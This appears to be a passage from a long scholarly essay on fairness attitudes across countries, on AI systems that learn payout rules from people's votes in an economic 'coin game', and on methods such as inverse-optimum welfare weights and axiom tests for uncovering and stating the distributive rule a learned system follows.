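*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2000 experiment by James Konow in which students in Los Angeles divided the earnings of two other people who had done a task, mostly in proportion to performance. Konow explains such choices by an *accountability principle*, under which people are responsible for what they can control but not for what they can't. Under this principle, if two people each prepare 50 letters and the experimenter arbitrarily pays one of them double, the total should be divided equally. If one prepares 60 and the other 40 at the same rate of pay, it should be divided 60 to 40. Payment by fraction of endowment applies the same idea to the coin game.

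Not everyone accepts this principle. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen and colleagues had Norwegian students choose how much to invest and then assigned each a rate of return by chance. The students were paired up, and each proposed a division of the pair's total earnings. If person 1 invested a₁ at a rate of p₁, person 2 invested a₂ at p₂, and the total is X, three views give person 1 different shares:

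- egalitarian: X / 2
- meritocratic: X × a₁ / (a₁ + a₂)
- libertarian: X × a₁p₁ / (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)

Suppose person 1 invested 200 at a rate of 4 and person 2 invested 100 at a rate of 2, for a total of 1,000. Person 1 deserves 500 on the egalitarian view, 667 on the meritocratic view and 800 on the libertarian view. Cappelen and colleagues estimated that about 44 percent of the students were egalitarian, 38 percent meritocratic and 18 percent libertarian. They called the meritocratic view "liberal egalitarian", the name Koster and colleagues later gave to payment by fraction.

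### Taking self-interest out of the judgment

The students were dividing money partly for themselves, and their choices reflected that. Almås and colleagues model such a person as maximizing

y − β(y − m)² / (2X),

where y is what the person takes, m is the share they consider fair, and β is how much they care about fairness. The best choice is y = m + X/β, so people take more than their fair share, and the excess shrinks as β grows.

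This makes individual choices hard to interpret. If person 1 takes 700 of the 1,000 coins, they could be an egalitarian with a β of 5, who thinks 500 would be fair and takes an extra 200, or a meritocrat with a β of 30, who thinks 667 would be fair and takes an extra 33. A system trained on this choice alone couldn't distinguish a somewhat selfish egalitarian from a scrupulous meritocrat. Cappelen and colleagues separated the two types by observing each student in several pairs and fitting a statistical model. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, still consider the problem largely unsolved, since most experiments either remove self-interest or can't separate it from people's ideals.

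*Spectator experiments* remove it. Two workers do a task, and a third person, the spectator, decides how to divide their real earnings. Spectators gain nothing from either worker's pay, so in the model they simply choose the share they consider fair. The researchers tell some spectators that a lottery decided who earned the money and others that the more productive worker earned it. They can then estimate how common each view is:

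- Egalitarians are the share of spectators who divide equally even when performance decided the earnings.
- Libertarians are the share who give the lucky worker everything when a lottery decided them.
- Meritocrats are the share who give more to the better performer, minus the share who give more to the lottery winner.

These are estimates for a population. Each spectator sees only one situation, so we can't tell whether a particular spectator who rewarded performance would also have rewarded luck.

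### Americans and Norwegians

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited about a thousand spectators in the United States and a thousand in Norway. Spectators could move any whole number of dollars between two workers, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. In a third version, a lottery decided the earnings, and the richer worker lost two dollars for each dollar the poorer one received.

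Across all three versions, 63 percent of Norwegians and 42 percent of Americans made the two workers' pay equal. Fifteen percent of Norwegians and 32 percent of Americans left the pay as it was. The average Gini coefficient of the chosen divisions was 0.24 among Norwegians and 0.43 among Americans. Conservatives accepted more inequality than others in both countries, but the gap between political camps was smaller than that between the countries.

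Meritocrats were no more common in the United States (an estimated 37.5 percent) than in Norway (42.5 percent). The countries differed mainly in the other two views. About 29 percent of Americans were libertarians and 15 percent were egalitarians, compared with about 14 and 36 percent of Norwegians.

Almås and colleagues agree with a referee that "libertarian" in this experiment means finding the existing distribution fair. They connect that to the libertarian principle of leaving people's holdings alone, but a spectator with this label could also have left the money where it was out of caution or indifference. The spectators knew that the workers would never learn their original earnings, which limited the role of expectations.

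In both countries, the switch from luck to performance had a large effect, while the cost of redistribution had almost none. Almås and colleagues point out that utilitarians with a standard utility function would instead ignore how the inequality arose and redistribute less when redistribution destroys money. The AI Economist's welfare formulas also don't depend on the source of a worker's coins, so a planner that maximizes those formulas can't follow the most common view in either country.

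### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, using the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. The workers came from the same online labour market for every country, and the initial earnings were again $6 and nothing, adjusted for local prices. Spectators could leave the earnings alone, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. When redistribution was costly, the second choice became $3.60 and $1.20, and the third became $2 each.

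These choices correspond to Gini coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0. In slides from an earlier presentation of the study, Almås and colleagues (2020) estimated that switching the source of inequality from luck to performance raised the average coefficient by 0.26, while introducing a cost of redistribution raised it by only 0.05, even though equalizing pay then destroyed a third of the money. So people around the world cared much more about how the inequality arose than about the money lost through redistribution. In a survey experiment reported in *Is inequality always unfair?*, Ferreira, Gisselquist and Tarp (2025) likewise found that people in two poorer countries, Mozambique and Viet Nam, accepted inequality more readily when it came from merit than when it came from luck.

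This difference varies greatly between countries. It was smallest in India and China and largest in Canada and Australia, according to the 2020 slides. When a lottery had decided the earnings, Norwegians left the least inequality and Chinese spectators left the most. In *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that the libertarian view was most common in China and India. He added that luck may mean different things in different cultures, and that some cultures hold that nothing happens by chance.

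Meritocrats make up a larger share of the population in richer countries on average, with a correlation of 0.62 between that share and the logarithm of national income per person. But the contrast isn't simply between the West and everyone else, since Jordan and Egypt were among the five countries that left the least inequality when luck decided the earnings. When performance decided them, Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi left the least.

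The global share of each view is less certain. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, in *A global geography of justice*, gives about 50 percent meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. If 30 percent divided the earnings equally when performance decided them, at most 70 percent gave the better performer more. For meritocrats to make up 50 percent, at most about 20 percent can have given the lottery winner more, which limits the average Gini coefficient in the lottery condition to 0.20, but the newspaper reports 0.366. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or the newspaper used a different definition. The 2025 abstract reports only that the meritocratic view is most prevalent in the Western world and that the other two have substantial support in many countries.

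Sorting people into three types also hides intermediate views. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most respondents took intermediate positions and few were strictly egalitarian or libertarian. Their unpaid survey gave nearly the same results as an experiment with real money, and people's answers were stable over time. The categories also depend on the question asked. A policy brief, IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), classifies 38.7 percent of respondents as "opportunity meritocrats", who want to redistribute initial opportunities, and 35.2 percent as libertarians, who want no redistribution.

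### How another electorate might change the rule

No published experiment seems to have retrained a vote-maximizing system with voters from different countries, so any prediction has to combine these spectator results with what researchers know about the coin game.

Suppose spectators with no money at stake voted between payment by fraction, which cancels the luck of the starting endowments, and payment by coins, which preserves it. Meritocrats should prefer fractions and libertarians should prefer coins. Egalitarians should also prefer fractions, because the result is usually more equal. If we exclude people who fit none of the three types, fractions would win about 64 percent of the American vote and 85 percent of the Norwegian vote. A referee trained on either country's votes would choose the same rule, even though the two populations hold quite different views.

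Spectators in China or India might choose payment by coins. Most people there opposed redistributing gains from chance, according to *Luck or merit?*, a University of Zurich press release on AlphaGalileo. The rule a global electorate chose would therefore depend on how the designer sampled voters. China and India supplied about a tenth of the respondents in the 60-country study but have more than a third of the world's population.

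The voting method can matter as much as the country. In the experiment with Americans and Norwegians, equal pay was the most common choice in both countries, so a system that picks the most popular division would choose it in both. But 58 percent of Americans chose an unequal division, and nearly all of them left the worker with the initial earnings better off than the other worker. If people prefer divisions closer to their own choice, a partial transfer could beat equal pay in a head-to-head vote among Americans but not among Norwegians.

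Actual players in the coin game have money at stake, so their country should affect their votes less. A tail with two coins can earn twice as much under payment by fraction as under payment by coins, so even a tail who thinks inequality from luck is fair has a strong reason to vote for fractions. Differences between countries should affect votes more when most voters would earn about the same under each rule.

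The harsh treatment of low givers might also change if the virtual players were trained on people from other places. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a contribution game in 16 cities and let players pay to punish one another. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed more than they did. Virtual players trained on such groups could respond to payouts differently from the British and American players in the original data, so a new electorate could change both the votes and the contributions that lead to them.

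### Winning votes at a minority's expense

Even if a system learned the rule that most people in a population approve, that rule could still treat a minority unfairly. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have the same "tyranny of the majority" problem as other democratic methods. They consider the problem less serious in the coin game, where the disadvantaged players are the majority. For other uses, they suggest adding terms that protect minorities to the objective, much as laws do.

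Such protections lose votes. In one game, everyone starts with ten coins, one player gives 3 coins a round and the others give 9 each. A referee who pays the low giver nothing can expect 2.7 of the four simulated votes against a referee who pays in proportion to contributions. Under a new law that nobody may get back less than they put in, the low giver must receive 3 coins and the others get 15 each, and the referee can expect only 2.2 votes. This would still beat the proportional referee, but a system trained only to win votes would never add the protection itself.

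The proposal also returns to designers some of the value judgments that training on votes was meant to spare them, because someone has to decide which minorities need protection and how much. The low giver in the example is a minority of one, and some people would say she deserves to get nothing back. Designers choose a distributive principle whether or not they protect her. If voters chose the protections instead, the same majority could reject them.

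### Judging without knowing one's place

People in the coin game voted mostly for the referee that paid them better. Such a majority shows which rule benefits more people, but that is weak evidence that the rule is fair. Two remedies are to have spectators vote and to have people choose a rule before they know which position they will occupy.

Weidinger and colleagues tried the second remedy in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants chose whether an AI assistant helping a group should maximize the group's total or give priority to the worst-off member. Those behind the veil, who didn't know their own position in the group, chose priority for the worst off more often than those who knew theirs. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. Participants behind the veil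 also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices and were more likely to stand by them after learning their position.

People behind a veil of ignorance don't always favour the worst off, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups showed. Their participants had more principles to choose from, including maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and discussed the choice before deciding. If an experimenter offers only maximising the total and giving priority to the worst off, people who would prefer a compromise have to choose one of the extremes.

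A choice behind the veil also depends on how people are expected to behave under each rule. Suppose someone has an equal chance of being any of the four players in the coin game, and each tail starts with two coins. If everyone gives everything, payment by fraction leaves each player with 6.4 coins a round. Payment by coins leaves the head with 16 and each tail with 3.2, which is also 6.4 on average. Anyone who dislikes risk should then choose payment by fraction. But if the head stops giving under payment by fraction, she keeps her 10 coins and each tail gets 3.2. In that case, payment by coins is better for the head and no worse for the tails.

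Removing self-interest also has a drawback. Spectators don't have to live under the rule they choose, and they may overlook burdens that participants would notice. A low-paid worker who votes for higher wages stands to gain, but also knows things about the work that a spectator doesn't. Fehr and Wu recommend asking the same people to judge as spectators and then to choose as participants, which would show how much their answers change.

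### Approval that circumstances have shaped

People can also approve of a rule because they have grown used to it. In the 60-country study, people from more unequal societies left more inequality between the workers, and the same pattern appeared between regions. The researchers don't know which came first, because accepting inequality could sustain it as well as result from it.

Other studies show that experience can affect fairness views. Almås and colleagues describe a randomized trial in the United States in which, more than two years later, children who had attended preschool were more egalitarian than a control group. In another study, people who had experienced unemployment became less willing to let others keep their earnings. Among Norwegian schoolchildren, most fifth-graders are egalitarian, but from seventh grade the meritocratic view is the most common. The age pattern may come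 from brain development, culture, schools that reward performance, or a combination of these.

The difference between China and Norway appears early. Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) asked adults in Shanghai and Norway to divide pay between two children. According to NHH's *Fair or Unfair?*, the adults in Shanghai tolerated more inequality than the Norwegians did and cared less whether merit or chance had caused it. They also agreed more strongly that children should learn that life isn't always fair, and adults who agreed more strongly allowed more inequality. Adults who teach this lesson could be describing the world honestly, or training children to accept unfairness that adults could change.

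A system that learns from such approval could strengthen the attitudes it learned from. If it preserves an inequality because people accept it, their children may grow up thinking the inequality is normal. Fehr and Wu argue that institutions respond to people's ideas of fairness and also affect which comparisons people make and which outcomes seem deserved.

One reply is to give more weight to views that people still hold after learning about alternatives. This helps where approval rests on a mistake, such as a belief that no other tax system could work, but it helps less where people know the alternatives and still prefer what they have. A critic who wants to discredit that preference as "adapted" needs some reason beyond the fact that upbringing produced it, since upbringing also produced the Norwegians' dislike of luck-based inequality.

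### Wording, information and deliberation

Approval also depends on how someone presents the choice. Fehr and Wu argue that many people hold several ideals and that the wording, the group or the institution makes one more prominent. If so, a survey's finding that 40 percent of respondents are meritocrats may depend partly on its questions. The equal split shown on the coin game's screens may have had this kind of effect.

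Some changes in wording should change people's answers, however, because they add a relevant fact, such as telling a spectator that a lottery decided who got the $6. It would be more troubling if people answered differently when asked whether to "share" the same money rather than "redistribute" it, since the facts haven't changed. A designer could test a learned rule by describing the same payouts in several ways and checking whether people still approve.

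Deliberation is a more ambitious remedy. People who hear one another's reasons may notice facts or interests that a single presentation hid. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students discussed the principles before choosing, but the players in the coin game learned about the referees by playing and then voted, without discussing what a fair referee should do. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann criticized this aspect of Democratic AI in comments to *New Scientist* (2022). She argued that democracy involves citizens meeting and deliberating as equals, not only getting the policy they like best.

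This criticism concerns how people reached the decision, so a larger majority wouldn't answer it. Most of the votes used to train the network also came from simulated players, who can't object to a proposal or suggest another. Koster and colleagues say they don't support "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to adopt or reject. If those representatives hold a real debate and can reject the rule, that answers much of the criticism. It also means the vote in the game doesn't justify the rule by itself.

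Confident speakers can dominate a deliberation, and the group may reach agreement because dissenters give up. A designer who trains a system on the group's conclusions also has to decide who takes part and what information they receive, and either decision could favour one distributive principle.

### Are popular judgments evidence about justice?

The political philosopher David Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) that a theory of justice should draw on the beliefs of the people who would live by it. Philosophers already test theories against their own judgments about cases, but those judgments may reflect an unusual education or social position, so asking many people gives a broader test. Konow makes the related argument that when spectators who know the facts and have nothing to gain agree on a division, their agreement is better evidence of what is fair than a bargain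 between interested parties.

On Miller's account, evidence for a fairness rule has to come from the kind of relationship the rule would govern. He associates need with close communities such as families, desert with people who cooperate for mutual gain, and equality with fellow citizens. The coin game most resembles cooperation for gain. Votes in the game might then support a desert rule for business partners but provide little evidence about how a state should treat its citizens or how a charity should divide food.

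Other philosophers deny that such surveys bear on what justice requires. Adam Swift, in *Public Opinion and Political Philosophy* (1999), distinguishes what people believe about justice from whether those beliefs are true. Public opinion matters to a government that wants workable and legitimate policies, but large majorities have approved of serious injustices, including the exclusion of women from voting. If approval made a rule fair, reformers who opposed such rules would have been wrong until a majority agreed with them.

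Miller can reply that popular judgments are evidence but not proof. Reformers often persuaded people by appealing to beliefs they already held, for instance that the law should treat people equally unless there is a good reason not to. On this view, a vote should count for more when it fits people's other judgments and they stand by it after hearing objections. Approval of the learned referee could then count as modest evidence for paying by fraction, since spectators in many countries also object to inequality caused by luck. The near-zero payouts below one half have much less support of this kind, because spectator experiments rarely ask how severely to treat people who contribute a little.

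The 60-country study is a problem for both Miller and Konow. Its spectators had no stake in the result and knew how the inequality arose, yet they disagreed deeply about luck. Perhaps many of them were mistaken, or fairness depends on local practices, or the word "luck" didn't mean the same thing to everyone. More votes of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

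## How can a hidden distributive rule be found and stated?

Somebody has to work out what a learned rule is before people can argue about whether it is fair. How hard that is depends on their access to the system. An outsider may have only a record of past payouts. A regulator might also be able to feed the system new cases, and the developer can retrain it.

### One payout, many rules

Koster and colleagues wrote a family of payout rules to find a training opponent. The rules have two parameters: v ranges from 0, where contributions are counted in coins, to 1, where they are counted as fractions of endowment, and w is the weight on a player's own contribution. An auditor can use the same family to describe a hidden rule by searching for the v and w that reproduce the recorded payouts.

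Suppose the record contains a single round of the coin game. The head gave 5 of her 10 coins, each tail gave 2 of 2, and the referee paid the head 4.0 coins. For this round, the family predicts that the head receives

v × (5.03 − 2.51w) + (1 − v) × (3.20 + 4.80w).

Setting v = 0.73 and w = 1 gives 4.0, and so does setting v = 0 and w = 0.17. The first rule pays people only for their own contributions, measured mostly as a fraction of what they had. The second is close to equal division, which is w = 0.25. Infinitely many other settings also fit, such as v = 1 with w = 0.41. The tails' payouts don't help distinguish these settings, because every rule in the family splits the remaining 13.6 coins equally among three tails who behaved identically.

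The two rules come apart as soon as the head gives a different amount:

| Head gives (tails give everything) | Head's payout if v = 0.73, w = 1 | Head's payout if v = 0, w = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 5.33 |

In the top row, the head gives nothing and the tails give everything, so the head receives 3.2 × (1 − w), whatever v is. The auditor can therefore work out w from that round alone, and then v from the original round. If all four players start with ten coins, she can't work out v from any round, and if they also give the same amount, she can't work out w either, however many such rounds she has. She needs rounds for which the candidate principles give different payouts, and a record of ordinary play may contain few of them.

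Two good rounds identify the true rule only if it belongs to the family. A referee might pay by fraction but give nothing to anyone who contributes less than half. When the head gives nothing, she receives 0 coins, which implies w = 1. When everyone gives everything, she receives 6.4, which implies v = 1. The auditor would conclude that the referee follows the liberal egalitarian rule. The mistake shows only in a third round, where the head gives 3 coins and receives nothing instead of the 1.31 she would get under that rule. So it helps to keep some rounds out of the fit and use them to test it.

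The difference between two rules' fitted numbers can also be a poor measure of how different the rules are. At w = 0.25, for example, v = 0 and v = 1 give the same rule. Koster and colleagues instead compared rules by how they paid heads and tails. They simulated ten-round games under 100 combinations of v and w and drew a map that places rules with similar payouts close together.

### Welfare weights behind a tax schedule

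Economists have a similar problem with governments, which publish their tax rates but rarely the value they place on a euro for one person compared with another. They can infer those values with the *inverse-optimum method*, which assumes that existing policy is optimal, as Trott and colleagues did for the pandemic. "Optimal" here means only that no small, budget-neutral reform of the tax system would raise the weighted sum of people's gains and losses, which is the definition Saez and Stantcheva (2013) use in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*.

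Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, explain the calculation with a thought experiment. The government takes one more euro from everybody who earns more than Y. It loses some of this revenue because people who earn about Y now work less, and it shares out the rest equally among the whole population. If the existing taxes are optimal, the benefit of the handout exactly matches the harm to people above Y. In a standard version of the model, this means that

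average weight of people earning more than Y = 1 − e × a × t / (1 − t),

where t is the tax rate on an extra euro at Y, and a compares the number of people who earn about Y with the number who earn more. The *elasticity* e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra euro rises by 1 percent. The weights average 1 across the population.

The result depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, quote an example from two other economists, in which the top US tax rate is 42.5 percent. The first and third rows below are theirs, and the formula supplies the others with a = 1.5:

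| Assumed elasticity | Implied weight on top earners |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | −0.33 |

The same tax rate is thus consistent with both a government that values a top earner's dollar at almost three quarters of the average and one that doesn't value it at all. In the last row the weight is negative, so the government would count a loss to the rich as a gain. Bourguignon and Spadaro found negative weights for the richest French taxpayers under some plausible elasticities. With lower elasticities, the weights were positive and fell as income rose, as one would expect.

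A negative weight on the rich can arise without anyone wanting to hurt them. Bourguignon and Spadaro point out that odd weights may be a sign of wrong assumptions about how people work. If the assumptions are right, a negative weight means that taxes are so high that lowering some of them would raise more revenue. Bergstrom and Dodds (2026), in *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, prove a version of this for much more complicated tax systems. When their method produces negative weights, some reform would benefit some people and harm nobody.

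*Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates that the US tax system implies weighting a benefit to the poor about 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as the same benefit to the rich. This is because the government could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. The weight is therefore the amount the rich forgo so that the poor can have one more dollar, and the tax system can imply it without anyone in government believing it is right.

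Such weights may not express a society's values. Lockwood and Weinzierl applied the method to US taxes from 1979 to 2010 and found that, from 1987 on, rates on high earners were much lower than standard analyses recommend. They conclude that at least one common belief must be wrong. Policy may not reflect what the public wants, the public may think that taxes discourage work far more than economists estimate, or the public may care more about top earners' incomes than economists usually assume. Large majorities tell pollsters that high earners should pay more, which supports the first explanation. But answers in Lockwood and Weinzierl's own survey depended on what information people received, so they don't rule out the third.

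Even with the right elasticity, a tax schedule reveals only the average weight on people at each income. Suppose half the people who earn 40,000 euros are disabled, and everyone at that income would benefit equally from an extra euro. Weights of 1 for everybody fit the schedule as well as weights of 1.5 for disabled people and 0.5 for the rest, because the schedule treats them all alike. Bergstrom and Dodds show that infinitely many welfare functions usually fit a given schedule. They warn against using any one of these functions to judge large reforms, since the answer would depend on the analyst's choice. For small reforms, the averages are enough. If a society's real weight on people at some income is higher than the implied weight, lowering their taxes and balancing the budget with an equal change for everyone would be an improvement.

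An auditor could test the method on a learned planner whose objective is known, such as the AI Economist. If the method failed to recover weights that the programmers had specified, its results for planners with unknown objectives would be hard to trust.

### Favoured, or just helped more?

A policy can put a group first because it gives that group more weight, or because the group benefits more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate these two explanations by estimating how much each household gains. If a grant raises one household's well-being by 30 units and another's by 20, a policy that ranks them equally gives the first household two thirds of the second's weight.

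The researchers applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor families in 1997 and used a poverty score to decide who was eligible. Administrators had chosen at random which of 506 villages would start first, so the researchers could estimate the programme's effects on consumption, children's sick days and missed school for different kinds of household. The score ranked indigenous households 47 percent higher than similar households. But indigenous households also gained far more from the money, so the ranking implied a welfare weight 11.7 percent lower for them. With equal weights for everyone, their priority would have been about four times that of similar households, instead of about one and a half times.

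No official seems to have decided to value indigenous families less. Officials built the score to predict which households were poor, without accounting for how much each would gain. The lower weight is an implicit principle in the strict sense, and it can be found only by comparing the ranking with its effects.

The estimate has weaknesses. Björkegren and colleagues have to assume that any outcome they leave out has no value. If officials were biased against an ethnic group and the analysis left out ethnicity, the bias could look like a preference about income. Officials may also have been wrong about who would benefit. The weights on health and schooling were so imprecise that the best estimate gave a negative value to preventing a child's sick day, which presumably no one intended.

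The same ambiguity affects the coin game. A referee may pay the head well to win her vote, or because it needs her coins to win the votes of others. An auditor can't tell which from the payouts alone and would also need to know how the head's contributions change with her payout.

### Learning a welfare function from choices

Another approach starts from choices between outcomes and looks for the social welfare function that best explains them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study the family of *power means*,

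M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. At p = 1 this is a weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted form of Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. The learner has to estimate p and, unless someone supplies them, the weights.

Suppose a planner could give two people utilities of 9 and 1, or 4 each, and chooses 4 each. If the planner weights them equally, p must be at most 0.5, which means the planner dislikes inequality. But a planner with p = 1, who has no objection to inequality, would make the same choice if the first person's weight were below 3/8. The choice could therefore reflect either a concern for equality or a bias against the first person. Swapping the two people's utilities in the unequal option shows which it is, because an egalitarian planner with equal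 weights would still choose 4 each, while the biased planner would choose 1 for the first person and 9 for the second.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove how much data this kind of learning needs. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from 100 people to 10,000 about doubles it. If the weights are unknown, the same increase multiplies it by about 200. If each comparison has a known probability ρ of pointing the wrong way, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10 percent are wrong and 25 when 40 percent are.

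These guarantees cover how well the learned function predicts choices like those in the data, not whether its p is correct. Two functions can agree on nearly all past decisions and still disagree about an unusual one, perhaps one where somebody could lose everything.

To test their algorithm, Pardeshi and colleagues used the preference models of 18 stakeholders from Lee and colleagues' food-donation project. They generated artificial decisions from a welfare function they had chosen and checked whether the algorithm could recover it. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. When the function gave strong priority to the worse off (p = −1.62), estimates of p varied more, possibly because changing p has less effect on the choices in that range. The experiment shows that the method can find a known rule, but not which rule the charity's dispatchers were following.

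The method also assumes everyone's utilities are known. If an analyst overstates how much one group benefits, the algorithm may lower that group's weight to fit the planner's choices, which would make the analyst's error look like prejudice by the planner. Pardeshi and colleagues leave estimated utilities to future work.

### Putting new cases to the system

An auditor who can query the system can create informative cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. The most thorough approach is to try every possible input. This is feasible for the coin-game referee because it has no memory. When the head has 10 coins and each tail has 2, there are 11 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 297 possible sets of contributions. Koster and colleagues ran their network on a complete set like this and plotted the head's share against her own contribution and the tails' average.

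Averaging made the plot readable, but it hid the differences between individual tails. Three tails who each give one coin have the same average as tails who give 0, 1 and 2, so the plot can't show whether the referee treats the head the same way in both cases, or how it treats the tail who gave nothing. The full table of 297 cases shows both. But if a referee also took the previous round into account, the table would have more than 88,000 cases, and each further round would multiply that number by 297. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that more expressive networks are often harder to interpret, and advise researchers to work out which problems need them.

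When there are too many cases to list, an auditor can test general properties instead. An and Du describe the axioms of social choice theory as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems. For example:

- *Symmetry*: if two players with the same endowment swap contributions, their payouts should swap too.
- *Reward for giving*: of two players with the same endowment, the one who gives more should not get less back.
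- *The transfer principle*: moving a coin from a richer person to a poorer one, without making the poorer one the richer of the two, should not lower the score.

The second test would have immediately exposed the odd rule with w = 0.17, which pays people more for holding back even though it looks close to equal division. If all four players have ten coins and only one gives, the rule pays the giver 2.67 coins and each of the others 4.44.

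The transfer principle applies to the objective, so checking it requires the formula or a good estimate of it. The AI Economist's product of equality and productivity satisfies the principle. Koster and colleagues' voting formula sometimes violates it, because when two players are both well behind the rival's payouts, the formula can give a higher score if one of them gets all the available coins. A designer who thinks the formula favours the poor might not expect that.

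Testing can prove that a system violates an axiom, but not that it satisfies the axiom in cases nobody tried. In An and Du's auction example, designers search for the lie that would benefit a bidder most. A weak search can miss profitable lies, leading designers to underestimate how much bidders could gain by lying. Designers can avoid this problem by building a property into the network's architecture, as Koster and colleagues did with symmetry. Researchers can also prove some properties of a finished network, but so far only in restricted settings.

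An auditor can also borrow cases from spectator experiments, for instance by asking a system to divide money between two workers, first when a lottery decided their earnings and then when their performance did. This works only if the system can take the relevant fact into account. A language model can be told that the earnings came from a lottery. The coin-game referee's inputs include endowments and contributions but not where the endowments came from, so the auditor can tell from the list of inputs that the referee must treat ten coins won by chance like ten coins earned by work.

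Language models pose a different problem because the wording of a question can change the standard they apply. Carefully constructed cases help. Han and colleagues limited their treasure divisions so that different standards of fairness wouldn't overlap, and repeated the test with siblings, competitors and refugees instead of pirates. The broad pattern stayed the same, so the pirate story probably didn't produce it.

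### Replacing the network with a sentence

After enough queries, an auditor may be able to write a simple rule that imitates the system. For the coin game, the rule might be "Pay people in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave, but pay nothing to anyone who gave less than half." The first check is how often the rule's payout differs from the system's, especially near the threshold and in situations that players actually reach.

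Small errors can still matter, because people respond to payouts. If the network pays a little to a head player who gives 4 coins and the one-sentence rule pays her nothing, she may keep giving under the network but stop under the rule. After a few rounds, the two rules would produce quite different games. A simplified rule therefore has to be tested in new games played under it. For the flower game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested their condensed formula on simulated players before comparing it with the planner in games with people.

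If the simple rule does about as well as the network, the designer can use it instead, and the public description is then exactly true because it is the rule. If the designer keeps the network, the description is only a summary and should come with its error rate.

### Retraining with one thing changed

None of these methods shows where a rule came from. To find that out, a developer has to retrain the system with one design choice changed, as Koster and colleagues did when they replaced imitation players with selfish ones. A useful next experiment for the coin game would be to train the referee on groups with three rich players and one poor one. If it still paid by fraction, the number of poorer voters couldn't fully explain the rule.

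The results of retraining can also vary by chance. Oin and colleagues' network planner, for example, succeeded in seven of eight training runs even under the best training method. If a single retrained system behaves differently, the difference may be due to chance, so the developer should train several copies of both versions and compare the groups.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. In the coin game, the voting formula and the training opponent both favoured paying by fraction. If either was enough to produce the rule, removing only one would leave the rule unchanged, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. HCMD-zero removed both, which makes its similar result more informative. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Eight design choices with two options each make 256 versions, before any repeats.

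### What a published statement should contain

A statement such as "our system learned the rule that people prefer" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A short description of the coin-game referee could look like this:

| Item | Entry for the coin-game referee |
|---|---|
| Rule | Pays by fraction of endowment given, with almost nothing for those who give less than about half |
| Whose approval | Simulated players in training, modelled on people recruited online; then new groups of four from Britain and the United States, never with more than one richer player |
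| Welfare weights | Near a tie, a coin for a player endowed with 2 counts five times as much as a coin for a player endowed with 10 |
| Baseline | Payment by fraction as the opponent in training; an equal split on players' screens |
| Excluded options | Fines, keeping back part of the fund, rewards for earlier rounds |
| Close rivals | Payment by fraction without the penalty, which won 45.5 percent of votes overall and 54 percent when tails had 2 coins |

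Most of one group may approve of a rule that only a minority of another group supports, so the entry on approval should also say who objected. When endowments were unequal, most tail players but few head players preferred the learned referee to the libertarian rule, and a single total would hide that split.

If two rules win almost the same number of votes but treat the rich very differently, the votes can't justify choosing one over the other. The designer is then responsible for the choice and has to give another reason for it. Developers may still be tempted to leave out close rivals, since a narrow win makes the result look less impressive.

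The statement of the rule needs to list the excluded options because nobody could have voted for them. If players would have preferred a referee who forgives one bad round, the experiment could not have shown it. The exclusions can be reasonable, and the statement can give the reasons for them, such as wanting a mechanism that doesn't track individuals.

Publishing the weights lets people argue about aims. Björkegren and colleagues hope their method will shift debate from who should get a grant to what the grants are for and whose gains matter most. In 2021 they asked 315 Mexican residents how to prioritize households and what kinds of benefit mattered, then made a simple comparison between the answers and the weights implied by the original PROGRESA ranking. For most characteristics, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The residents seemed to value children's health and schooling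 more than the ranking implied, although those estimates were imprecise.

But weights are hard to interpret on their own. Few people could say whether they approve of a five-to-one ratio near a tie. So a statement of the rule should also include worked cases, preferably ones where the chosen rule and its closest rival disagree. For the coin game, the head who gives 3 of her 10 coins would be a good case.

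### Does disclosure change approval?

The coin-game players voted without reading the rule. They tended to vote for the referee they later named as more "transparent or predictable". But that answer, like their answers about fairness, may partly reflect how well the referee had paid them.

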